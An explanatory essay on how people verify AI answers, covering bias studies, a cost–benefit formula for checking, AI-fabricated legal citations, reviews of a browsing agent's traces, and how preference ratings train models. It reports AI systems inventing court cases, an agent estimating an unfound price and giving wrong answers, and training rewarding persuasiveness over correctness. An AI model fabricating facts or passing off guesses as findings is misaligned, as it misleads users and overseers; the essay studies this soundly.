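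Suppose a checker who is 75% confident in the AI's answer finds a forum comment saying that the posting rule doesn't cover withdrawals, and that such a comment is twice as likely to turn up if the AI is wrong as if it is right. The comment halves the odds that the AI is right, from 3:1 to 1.5:1, so the checker's confidence should drop to 60%. Another checker, also starting at 75%, finds only a textbook page confirming that the posting rule exists. That page would turn up whether the AI was right or wrong, so this checker's confidence shouldn't change.

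- Someone who reads the forum comment and stays at 75% is anchoring.
- Someone who reads the textbook page and becomes more than 75% confident is showing confirmation bias.
- Someone who lets the AI's verdict stand in for a search that would have been quick and useful is showing automation bias.
- Someone who moves to 60% after the forum comment and still accepts the answer is deferring reasonably, because 60% is better than the 40% chance of the other option.

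Psychologists first studied anchoring with numbers. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler and Strack, 2000) describes the best-known experiment, in which people saw a number that seemed to come from a wheel of fortune and then estimated the percentage of African nations in the United Nations. Their estimates averaged 45% if they had seen 65%, and 25% if they had seen 10%. Any shift towards the number was an error because it was unrelated to the question. People who shift towards an AI's answer may be justified, since it usually contains relevant information.

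Greenwald (1986) uses "confirmation bias" broadly, for any advantage a person's preliminary hypothesis has in their judgement. The narrower sense used here fits the freelancers who grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after searching. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, define automation bias as excessive compliance with a system that is wrong, and link it to using the system as a shortcut. In one study they cite, prescribing errors rose by 56.9% when a system wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable for a patient.

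All four people in the list accept the AI's answer, so acceptance rates alone don't distinguish them. Agudo and colleagues give the example of RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. These figures suggest automation bias but don't establish it, because the 18% covers only the high-risk ratings. If the system rates most prisoners as low risk and is usually right about them, agreeing with it most of the time could be sensible.

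The odds also determine how strong the evidence against an answer must be to justify rejecting it. When an adviser is right 75% of the time, the evidence must be more than three times as likely if the answer is wrong as if it is right. When an adviser is right 95% of the time, it must be more than 19 times as likely, so even a perfect reasoner will accept many of a good adviser's mistakes.

A person's own view is also evidence. Suppose a layperson who is right 60% of the time disagrees with the AI on a two-option question, and their errors are independent. The odds still favour the AI by 2 to 1, so the layperson should switch, even though they will sometimes give up a right answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* assumes that people have their own prediction, but a layperson may not have one on an expert-level question.

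Bayes' rule combines evidence by multiplication, so someone who weighed the same evidence correctly would be equally confident whether they saw the AI's answer first or last. If the order changes people's verdicts, they are either weighing the evidence badly or looking at different evidence.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Most experiments require participants to choose an answer, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let them decline to answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

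In the first experiment, 314 people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could ask it. In a repeat with 310 people and pre-recorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also tested the effect of money. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
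|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second (812 people) | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Third (843 people) | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fourth (853 people) | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

(The numbering counts the first experiment and its repeat as one.)

In the third experiment, without payment, people gave wrong answers to about 40% of the questions when they had no AI and 87% when they had it. This 47-point rise is larger than the 30-point fall in declined questions, so the AI must also have led people to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right.

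People with AI advice were also far more confident. In the second experiment, their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without AI. With payment, the averages were 74 and 38.

Payment made people with AI a little more willing to decline, but they were still far less willing than people without it. Based on the averages, paid participants with AI in the third experiment would have lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for those without. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments.

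The advice was nearly always wrong, so the researchers argue that people can't have been sensibly relying on a good tool. But the participants didn't know how often it was wrong. Someone who believes an AI is right three times in four should accept its answer over their own guess with a 30% chance of being right, stop saying "I don't know", and report a confidence of about 75, which is close to what people reported. The participants' mistake may have been overestimating how much an AI knows about small details in films.

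The effect of payment suggests that this is only part of the explanation. In the fourth experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, paid participants were right twice as often as unpaid ones (14% against 7%), although both groups saw the same kind of advice. Payment gave them no new information about the AI, so some unpaid participants had probably accepted answers they could have corrected. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether people looked anything up, and they haven't tested an AI that is usually right. With such an AI, many of the lost "I don't know" replies would become right answers.

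### A trusted assistant that turns wrong

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI assistant that has been helpful starts giving wrong answers. Their 917 participants each answered nine questions, in three rounds, about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. The answers were in YouTube clips of up to about four minutes. One group had only the videos, and another could also ask an AI assistant with access to them. A third group had the same assistant, but in the last round it gave plausible wrong answers more than 90% of the time.

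| Change in accuracy, compared with videos alone | Person watched the relevant segment | Person did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | +3 to +7 points | +27 to +35 points |
| Assistant that turned wrong | −5 to −9 points | −29 to −32 points |

Among people who hadn't watched the relevant video segment, those with the assistant got about 20% of their answers right once it began giving wrong answers, while those with only the videos got about 50%. Average confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5 in every group, including the one that got 20% right.

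These people needed no expertise to check the answers, because the evidence was in a short clip on the same screen. Yet in the last round they answered without watching the relevant segment for 45% of the questions about short videos and 60% of those about long ones. A minority became suspicious. For short videos, people asked the assistant and then checked the video for 7.9% of answers with the helpful assistant and 15.7% with the one that started giving wrong answers. For long videos, the shares were 9.9% and 13.8%.

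Automation bias describes this better than anchoring, because most of the people who were misled had skipped the video and so had no evidence to underweight. Skipping it was still a reasonable way to save time, since with the helpful assistant, people who didn't watch were only five to eight points less accurate than people who did. Based on the figures in the table, an assistant would have to be wrong about half the time before people who skip the video and keep trusting the assistant would do better without it.

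People in the experiment chose whether to watch, and those who did may have been more careful in general, so watching may protect people less than the table suggests. The researchers also had no group whose assistant was wrong from the start, so they couldn't measure how much of the trust came from the two good rounds.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

If seeing an answer first makes people's judgement worse, an obvious remedy is to have them give their own answer beforehand. This is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a step that slows people down so that they think before accepting advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such steps. Some people had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to get it.

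The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

| Right ingredient chosen | No AI | AI suggestion shown at once | AI suggestion with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

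When the AI was wrong, forcing steps reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%. But overall accuracy hardly changed, because people with a forcing step also followed correct suggestions less often. The last row, calculated from the other two, shows a loss of about five points on the three quarters of questions the AI got right and a gain of 19 points on the quarter it got wrong. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same rates would have left people with forcing steps slightly less accurate overall than people without them.

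The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is the best of them. People also rated the systems with forcing steps as more complex. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes this as a general trade-off, in which the steps that most reduce over-reliance are often the ones that annoy people most.

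*Who Goes First?* (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's estimates together with the image, and eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. The eight who answered first later changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses. When the AI's estimate conflicted with their diagnosis, they changed the diagnosis 5% of the time.

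Overall accuracy was 91% for radiologists who saw the AI's answer first and 90% for those who answered first. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because most findings were absent, and marking every finding absent would have scored 93%. It is more useful to separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. On the findings with the most reliable reference diagnoses, radiologists who answered first were right less often than those who saw the AI's answer first when the AI was right (94% against 96%), and more often when it was wrong (66% against 62%). If these small differences are real, answering first would improve accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time.

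Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer did not clearly take longer. They found the AI helpful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% for those who didn't answer first, though with so few people this difference could be due to chance. Those who answered first seem to have anchored somewhat less on the AI's answers and more on their own.

Laypeople may hold on to their first answers less firmly. Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to judge the guilt of three defendants from witness statements. An AI agreed with the statements in two cases and contradicted them in the third. In the third case, 66% of people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. But when the people who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and could revise their verdict, their accuracy dropped to 43%, which was not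 significantly better than the 34% for people who had seen the assessment from the start.

Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's wrong verdict, and 58 gave the right one. The other 67 must have chosen the middle option, a medium probability of guilt. That could be a reasonable response when strong testimony conflicts with a fairly reliable system, and it counts as an error only because the researchers knew which one was right.

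A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave a similar result. In the three cases where the AI was wrong, people who judged first gave guilt ratings about ten points closer to what the testimony suggested, on a scale of 0 to 100, than people who saw the AI's assessment first. But after seeing the wrong assessments, 31% of those who judged first were right in all three cases, compared with 30% of the other group. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting people decide first, using the AI only to flag possible mistakes, and having a third party settle any disagreement. This would preserve the first judgement but require another competent judge.

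Answering first takes more time for a layperson with an expert-level question. A serious first answer requires a search, so the person has to answer unaided and then check the supplied answer too, which uses up most of the time that the supplied answer might save. A quick guess is faster, but it did little to protect the freelancers who checked GPT-4, all of whom had recorded a guess before reading its answer.

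### Considering the opposite

Another remedy is to ask people why the answer might be wrong. Lord, Lepper and Preston tried this in *Considering the opposite* (1984) with two experiments, one on how people interpret new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Asking people to consider the opposite corrected their biases more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

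A specific instruction may work better because people don't notice what they have failed to think of. According to Mussweiler and Strack, someone who considers whether a car is worth 5,000 marks starts by testing that possibility, which makes reasons for a high price easier to remember than those for a low one. Earlier researchers had tried offering prizes for the best estimate and warning people which way the number would bias their estimates, but neither removed anchoring.

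To test the remedy outside a laboratory, an experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 mechanics and dealers and asked what it was worth. He mentioned to some that he thought it should sell for 2,800 marks, and to others 5,000. He also asked half of the experts why his figure might be wrong, and their estimates stayed closer together than the other half's.

In a second experiment, Mussweiler and Strack found that the effects of anchoring and of considering the opposite were additive. This suggests that listing objections pushes the estimate away from the anchor without removing the anchor's own effect. If so, it could also push people away from right answers. People can think of an objection to almost any answer, right or wrong, so a checker who was rightly 75% confident should still be 75% confident after thinking of one. In the sandwiching experiment with GPT-3.5, reading arguments for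 both options made people more cautious about right and wrong answers alike.

### Delaying the verdict

A system can also show its evidence before its verdict, so that people can judge the evidence for themselves. This is less drastic than leaving out the verdict. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a trial in which 552 American adults practised judging ten health claims. Some saw the AI's answer first, others saw the evidence first, and a third group practised working with sources. About eight days later, 474 of them returned to judge 16 new claims with evidence but no AI answer.

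Practising with the evidence first gave no detectable advantage over practising with the answer first. The evidence-first group's odds of a correct judgement were about 21% lower, a difference just short of statistical significance. For example, if the answer-first group had scored 70%, the evidence-first group would have scored about 65%.

With the AI's help, the answer-first group scored 89% and the evidence-first group 92%. On later practice claims without help, they scored 69% and 64%. The unaided claims always came last, so tiredness may explain some of the drop. Because the AI's answers were always correct, the trial could measure what people learned but not whether seeing evidence first helps them resist a wrong verdict.

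### Paying for accuracy

Payment has worked best when combined with feedback. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave people seven short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting one with a short rationale. In their third experiment, 238 of 450 people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right.

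Among people who consulted the assistant, payment and feedback raised the share of its wrong answers they rejected from 20% to 42%, and the share of its right answers they accepted from 88% to 92%. Unlike the forcing steps, this remedy helped people tell right answers from wrong ones without making them more suspicious in general.

| Correct answers | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
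|---|---|---|
| No AI (one puzzle per person) | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| AI available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Even with payment and feedback, people scored 19 points lower when the AI was wrong than when they had no AI. Without payment and feedback, the gap was 12 points. Payment and feedback also shrank the benefit of a correct AI answer from 26 points to 17, because people became better at solving the puzzles alone. Averaged over right and wrong AI answers, paid people scored 63.3% with the assistant, about the same as without it.

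In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, by contrast, a time limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy from 51.9% to 38.9% when the assistant was available.

Paying people can make them try harder, which helps with these puzzles because most adults know enough to solve them. Payment helped the freelancers checking GPT-4 much less, because they lacked the knowledge the questions required. Immediate feedback is even harder to provide for expert-level questions, since someone must already know the right answer.

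## Whether people check AI answers in everyday use

The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers searched for about 20 minutes per question because the researchers paid them to. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tenancy agreement at home isn't paid or told to check the answer and can accept it in seconds, in which case even a good method of checking makes no difference.

### When a check is worth the time

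Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss from an error nobody catches, and *c* the cost of checking. Checking pays when

*p*·*d*·*L* > *c*

Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, a layperson's check catches 30% of wrong answers, and acting on a wrong answer costs $50. The check saves an average of 0.1 × 0.3 × $50 = $1.50. For someone who values their time at $15 an hour, that is worth six minutes. A ten-minute check costs $2.50 of their time, so they would do better to accept the answer unchecked.

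The same assumptions about money and time give the longest check worth doing in other cases:

| Chance the answer is wrong | Check catches 30% of errors | Check catches 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 10% | 6 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 5% | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 1% | 36 seconds | 1 minute 48 seconds |

People have less reason to check AI answers as the answers improve. People who are bad at checking, as laypeople often are with expert-level questions, also have less reason to do it. Unless a lot is at stake, someone who wouldn't recognise a flaw in a legal argument can reasonably choose not to spend an hour looking for one.

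A small improvement in the AI can increase the number of errors that go undetected. Suppose a check takes six minutes and catches 90% of errors, and is worth doing when more than 3.3% of answers are wrong. If 4% are wrong, people check, and the errors they miss amount to 0.4% of answers. If the AI improves and only 3% are wrong, people stop checking and miss all of the errors. The users are still slightly better off because they save six minutes per answer, but anyone else who relies on those answers is worse off.

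The formula overstates the value of checking because it leaves out the right answers that people reject. If the checker in the first example also rejects 5% of right answers, at a cost of $20 each time, the value of the check falls by 0.9 × 0.05 × $20 = $0.90, to $0.60. If rejecting right answers costs more than catching errors saves, checking isn't worth doing even when it is free. The freelancers, who scored slightly below GPT-4, were roughly in this position.

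People also have to guess *p* and *d*. Someone who never checks is unlikely to notice that an AI is wrong more often than they thought.

### Mazes that are easy or hard to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people weigh costs and benefits in this way. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Sometimes it also drew its path through the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall.

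The path let people check the suggested exit without solving the maze, as in Fok and Weld's example. Vasconcelos and colleagues counted it as over-reliance whenever someone accepted a wrong suggestion, even if that person would have picked the same exit alone.

| What changed | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|
| A 25 × 25 maze instead of 10 × 10, with no path | Higher |
| A drawn path instead of none | Lower in 50 × 50 mazes, no clear change in smaller ones |
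| The path in words ("left, left, up") instead of drawn | Higher in 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 mazes |
| A path that turned blue after crossing a wall | Fell to 0%, though only 15 people saw it |
| 50 cents for each correct maze instead of 1 cent | Lower |

These results mostly fit the formula. People accepted more wrong suggestions when checking took more work, and fewer when the bonus for a correct answer was larger. The drawn path reduced over-reliance more than the fifty-fold increase in the bonus did. In another experiment, 76 people put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations for harder mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the drawn path to help in the 25 × 25 mazes too, but it did not.

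People who look at the drawn path catch nearly every error, so making the check easier is enough. A diagnosis with a simpler rationale also takes less time to check, but readers may be no better at spotting a mistake in it. The participants had also practised with the AI and learned immediately whether each practice answer was right, which gave them some idea of how often the AI was wrong. People who use a chatbot at home rarely get such feedback.

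### Who checks when checking is optional

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, a web search button appeared below each of the chatbot's answers. People could use it, visit any other site, or move on after ten seconds. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, 63 opened none, and the other 54 did so for only some questions. On any given question, 36–38% of participants opened no pages at all, not even another AI tool.

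People checked wrong answers no more often than right ones. Whether someone checked depended far more on the person than on the question, and people who generally trusted chatbots were less likely to check. Most participants seem to have started with a fixed estimate of *p* and applied it to nearly every answer. A person who could sense which answers were doubtful would catch more errors with the same number of searches.

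The bonus was too small to explain why so many people checked. A right answer earned 10 pence and the chatbot was wrong half the time, so even a perfect check gained 5 pence on average, which was the pay for about 14 seconds of work at the study's rate of £12.50 an hour. Perhaps people wanted to be right for its own sake, or thought the researchers expected them to search. They also knew that a browser extension was tracking them, and many others had dropped out when asked to install it. People at home, with nobody watching, may well check less.

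The researchers randomly assigned some participants to a warmer chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The warmer tone didn't change how often people checked its answers, but it roughly doubled their odds of agreeing with a wrong one, after adjusting for other factors.

Warmth may make people more likely to agree with a chatbot whether it is right or wrong. Yazan and colleagues stress the effect on wrong answers because the effect on right answers fell just short of statistical significance, but the two estimates are almost the same size. Warmth also didn't clearly reduce accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because some of the people it swayed would otherwise have chosen a different wrong option.

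### Clicks, chat logs and surveys

Records of ordinary use avoid the problem of people behaving differently in an experiment, but each kind captures only part of what people do.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, and 88% of those summaries cited at least three sources.

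| What people did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

People almost never open the sources of an AI summary, at least as their next step. This may be reasonable for most searches. If an error would cost $1, the summary has a 10% chance of being wrong, and checking the source catches 30% of errors, then checking is worth three cents, or about seven seconds of time valued at $15 an hour.

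The table doesn't show that the summaries caused people to click less, because the searches that produced summaries were different from those that didn't. Only 8% of one- or two-word searches produced a summary, compared with 53% of searches with ten or more words. Clicks are also an imperfect measure of checking, since people may click just to read more, and some people check a summary by searching again in different words. Pew Research Center didn't record whether the summaries were right, so its figures can't show whether people clicked more when a summary was wrong.

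*The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) examines what people said to the company's chatbot, Claude, in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. Each conversation had several exchanges, and Anthropic used its own models to classify them. People checked facts in 8.7% of the conversations and questioned the AI's reasoning in 15.8%.

Claude users checked facts less often when Claude produced something like a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool (5.5% of conversations, compared with 9.2% of others). Anthropic suggests that people may see less need to question work that looks finished. But users may also have tested the code elsewhere or shown the document to a colleague, and some of these outputs, such as a page design, contain few facts to check.

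The logs leave out any checks people make outside the chat, which could be most of them. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, about 55% of people opened an ordinary web page for a given question, while only 21–24% sent the chatbot a message, so someone with only the chat logs would have concluded that few people checked. The 8.7% is also a share of all conversations, including those with nothing worth checking.

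Surveys can cover checks that people make anywhere. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) describes a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted with the accounting firm KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025. According to KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% make mistakes in their work because of AI.

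The 66% is a share of people, not a share of AI output, and it doesn't show how often each person leaves an answer unchecked. If it includes people who have done this only once, people could still be checking a lot of the answers they use. Someone who checks 95% of them has a 64% chance of leaving at least one of the first 20 unchecked.

The figure for mistakes has a different weakness because people can report only the mistakes they know about. In KPMG's *Trust in AI global insights 2025 Australia snapshot* (2025), 57% of Australian workers said they had relied on unchecked output, fewer than in the global survey, but 59% said they had made mistakes, slightly more than in the global survey. The differences may mean nothing, but people who check more would probably also find more of their mistakes.

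### Invented cases in court filings

Court records show some of what happens when people don't check. In 2023, a New York judge penalised two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) estimated the total at 712 decisions by late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports more than 2,000 by mid-November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves.

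These people probably should have checked, according to the formula. A search of court records usually shows within a few minutes whether a cited case exists, which makes this one of the easiest things to verify in a legal document. Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour thinks there is a 1% chance that a citation is invented, and that filing an invented one would cost $5,000 in penalties and lost business. A check that always catches an invented case is then worth $50, or ten minutes of the lawyer's time.

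The effort of checking is therefore a poor explanation for these errors. A better one is that people believed *p* was close to zero. Someone without a lawyer may not know that a chatbot can invent a case with a plausible name and date. People may also not realise how much they are relying on AI. A Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) describes a senior British prosecutor who cited a case that didn't exist. The newspaper understood that the citation came from an AI response to a web search.

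The database can't show how common such failures are. beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* quotes Charlotin's warning that the database doesn't track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court. Nobody knows how many people used AI for a filing, checked it and removed the errors, so there is no total to compare the 2,000 decisions with. The rapid growth could come from wider use of AI, judges looking harder, or people checking less.

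The database also contains only errors that somebody noticed, and a case that doesn't exist is much easier to notice than a real case that doesn't support the argument. Hicks points out that AI can also produce arguments that subtly hurt the client. Finding those takes legal knowledge, so the database probably misses a larger share of them than of made-up cases.

### Reviewing the work of an agent

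Checking takes longer when an AI does more than answer a question. An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as visiting websites and comparing prices, and usually leaves a record of them, called a trace. A longer trace is more likely to contain an error, so checking it may be more useful, but the effort required can grow faster than the benefit.

Suppose each step takes 30 seconds to check and has a 1% chance of an error that spoils the result. With *d* = 0.3, *L* = $50 and time at $15 an hour, checking a ten-step trace costs $1.25 and is worth $1.43. Checking a 100-step trace costs $12.50 and is worth only $9.51, even though the result has a 63% chance of being wrong.

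Programmers already face the problem of checking AI answers. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents' code changes are consistently longer than the reference solutions to the same tasks. An agent can write tests for its code, but someone then has to check whether the tests capture what the programmer wanted. The paper cites an industry survey in which two thirds of developers said that half-finished AI solutions gave them more debugging to do.

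*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first, people ran three tasks at once and could read the full trace. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of these, the agent failed to find the child price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them found the right answer. Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and some had doubts that they didn't follow up. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

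The second study compared three summaries of the trace. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A short text explained the answer, with links from its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family didn't live in the state.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time | Value of a check (*p* = 0.1, *L* = $50) | Cost of the time at $15 an hour |
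|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes | $1.96 | $1.63 |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes | $2.61 | $1.62 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes | $3.26 | $2.19 |

(The last two columns apply the formula to the published results and leave out the cost of rejecting right answers.)

People caught the most errors with the specification, but they also took the longest. At these prices, the specification is worth $1.07 more than it costs, only slightly better than the text with links at 99 cents. If only 5% of the agent's answers were wrong, none of the three would be worth its cost. The real costs may be lower, since the times include thinking aloud and typing a response.

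The flowchart probably did worst because it drew attention to the agent's plan. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable, and it is easy to miss a mistake in one step of a sensible plan. The specification, by contrast, listed assumptions, so people could see which choices the agent had made without asking them. This explanation is tentative because each summary came with different tasks and people judged only about two dozen wrong answers with each.

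For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that linked the specification to the full trace, and compared it with the ordinary trace on a balanced set of tasks. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. The published figures imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so accuracy rose only because they rejected fewer right answers. They found errors faster with the linked display, in 230 seconds instead of 271.

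The new display also made people more confident when they were wrong. Those who accepted a wrong answer with the new display rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for those who had only the ordinary trace. The display's green ticks may have contributed, because they appeared beside any requirement the agent's trace recorded as met, even if it wasn't.

People in this study could open the websites themselves, and many redid the task, which may be why the two displays gave such similar results. They also had about five minutes for each answer and nothing else to do. Several said they would want a much lighter check in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

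## Ratings in place of written answers in AI training

AI developers pay people to judge answers because the judgements help train models. Developers also pay people to write answers, but since 2017 several leading projects have relied heavily on judgements, partly because the developers expected people to recognise good answers they could not have produced themselves.

### How the two kinds of data train a model

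Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used both demonstrations (written answers to imitate) and preference comparisons (judgements of which output is better) to turn GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions:

1. Contractors wrote demonstrations, and training made the model more likely to produce each successive word of them.
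2. The model wrote between four and nine answers to each of a new set of requests, and contractors ranked them.
3. A second model, the reward model, learned from these rankings to give each answer a score that predicts which answers people prefer.
4. The first model wrote more answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model replaces the human raters in the last step, because paying people to judge every answer would cost far too much.

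To turn comparisons into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which resembles the Elo system for rating chess players. If one answer scores *x* and another scores *y*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(*y* − *x*))

If the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, the formula gives the first answer a 73% chance of being preferred. If the rater does prefer it, the reward model's error is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater prefers the other answer, the error is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total error. If 73 out of 100 raters prefer the first answer, the total error is smallest when the scores differ by about 1. The score therefore reflects how often people prefer an answer, and the formula has no term for whether the answer is correct.

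The last step can turn a modest majority into near-certainty. To stop a model drifting too far from its starting point, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, subtracted a penalty from each score:

β × ln(new probability of the answer ÷ old probability)

Suppose a model can give only the two answers above and starts out equally likely to give either. With β = 0.2, the model gets the highest average reward by giving the preferred answer 99.3% of the time, even though 27% of raters prefer the other. Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05 for their main models, so a model like this one would almost always give the preferred answer if training reached its optimum. Training favors the majority's answer in the same way when that answer is wrong, so training on fallible ratings can reward persuasiveness over correctness.

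### A backflip that nobody could demonstrate

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train AI systems on tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it. For example, a person would find it hard to steer a robot with many joints and an unfamiliar body through a backflip. Jan Leike later named the ease of evaluation among his reasons for optimism about alignment.

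A rater watched two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, rated them equally good, or reported being unable to compare them. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. The researchers did the rating for this experiment themselves. In a later experiment, described in *Preference Transformer* (2023), 300 comparisons were enough to teach the same robot a double backflip.

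In most of the other experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the raters were contractors who had read only a sentence or two about the task and took three to five seconds per comparison. At the American minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36, more than the $25 of computing needed to train a system to play an Atari game.

These experiments can also test the raters unusually directly, because a computer can calculate the true score in a game or a standard robot task. The researchers compared contractors with a simulated rater who always preferred the clip with the higher true score. On the robot tasks, a human comparison was usually at least half as useful as a simulated one, and at best equally useful. In *Q\*bert*, the system trained by contractors never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. If so, people need to see enough of a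 task to judge it, even when it requires no expertise.

The researchers also allowed for careless raters by assuming that 10% of responses were random. This protects the reward model from occasional slips, but not from a mistake that most raters share.

### Summaries, web answers and instructions

Written answers take much longer to compare than video clips. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts, which took thousands of hours.

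The demonstrations for this project were summaries that people had written of their own posts. Raters preferred the largest model's summaries to these about 70% of the time, or about 65% after an adjustment for length. A smaller model trained on comparisons also beat a model ten times its size trained only on demonstrations.

This doesn't show that an hour of rating is worth more than an hour of writing. To find out, the researchers would have had to pay people to spend a similar amount of time writing high-quality summaries, train a model on those and compare the results. They considered this but found it too expensive. They still expected rating to be more practical for tasks where a good demonstration takes great skill or a long time.

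Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, studied a task closer to that of a layperson with a search engine. They trained GPT-3 to search the web, quote passages and write an answer about a paragraph long. People first demonstrated the whole process. Other people then compared pairs of the model's answers, each with its quotations.

The quotations were meant to spare raters from doing their own research, which Nakano and colleagues describe as difficult and subjective. They write that without sources, checking the facts often takes expertise even with a search engine. Quotations make the check easier by narrowing it to whether an answer matches the quoted passages. Raters still cannot see whether the model passed over a better source, so, as in the fact-checking experiments with quoted evidence, how much the quotations help depends on how well they were selected.

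The best WebGPT model wrote 64 answers to each question and gave the one with the highest reward-model score. Raters preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to those of a model trained only on the demonstrations 68% of the time.

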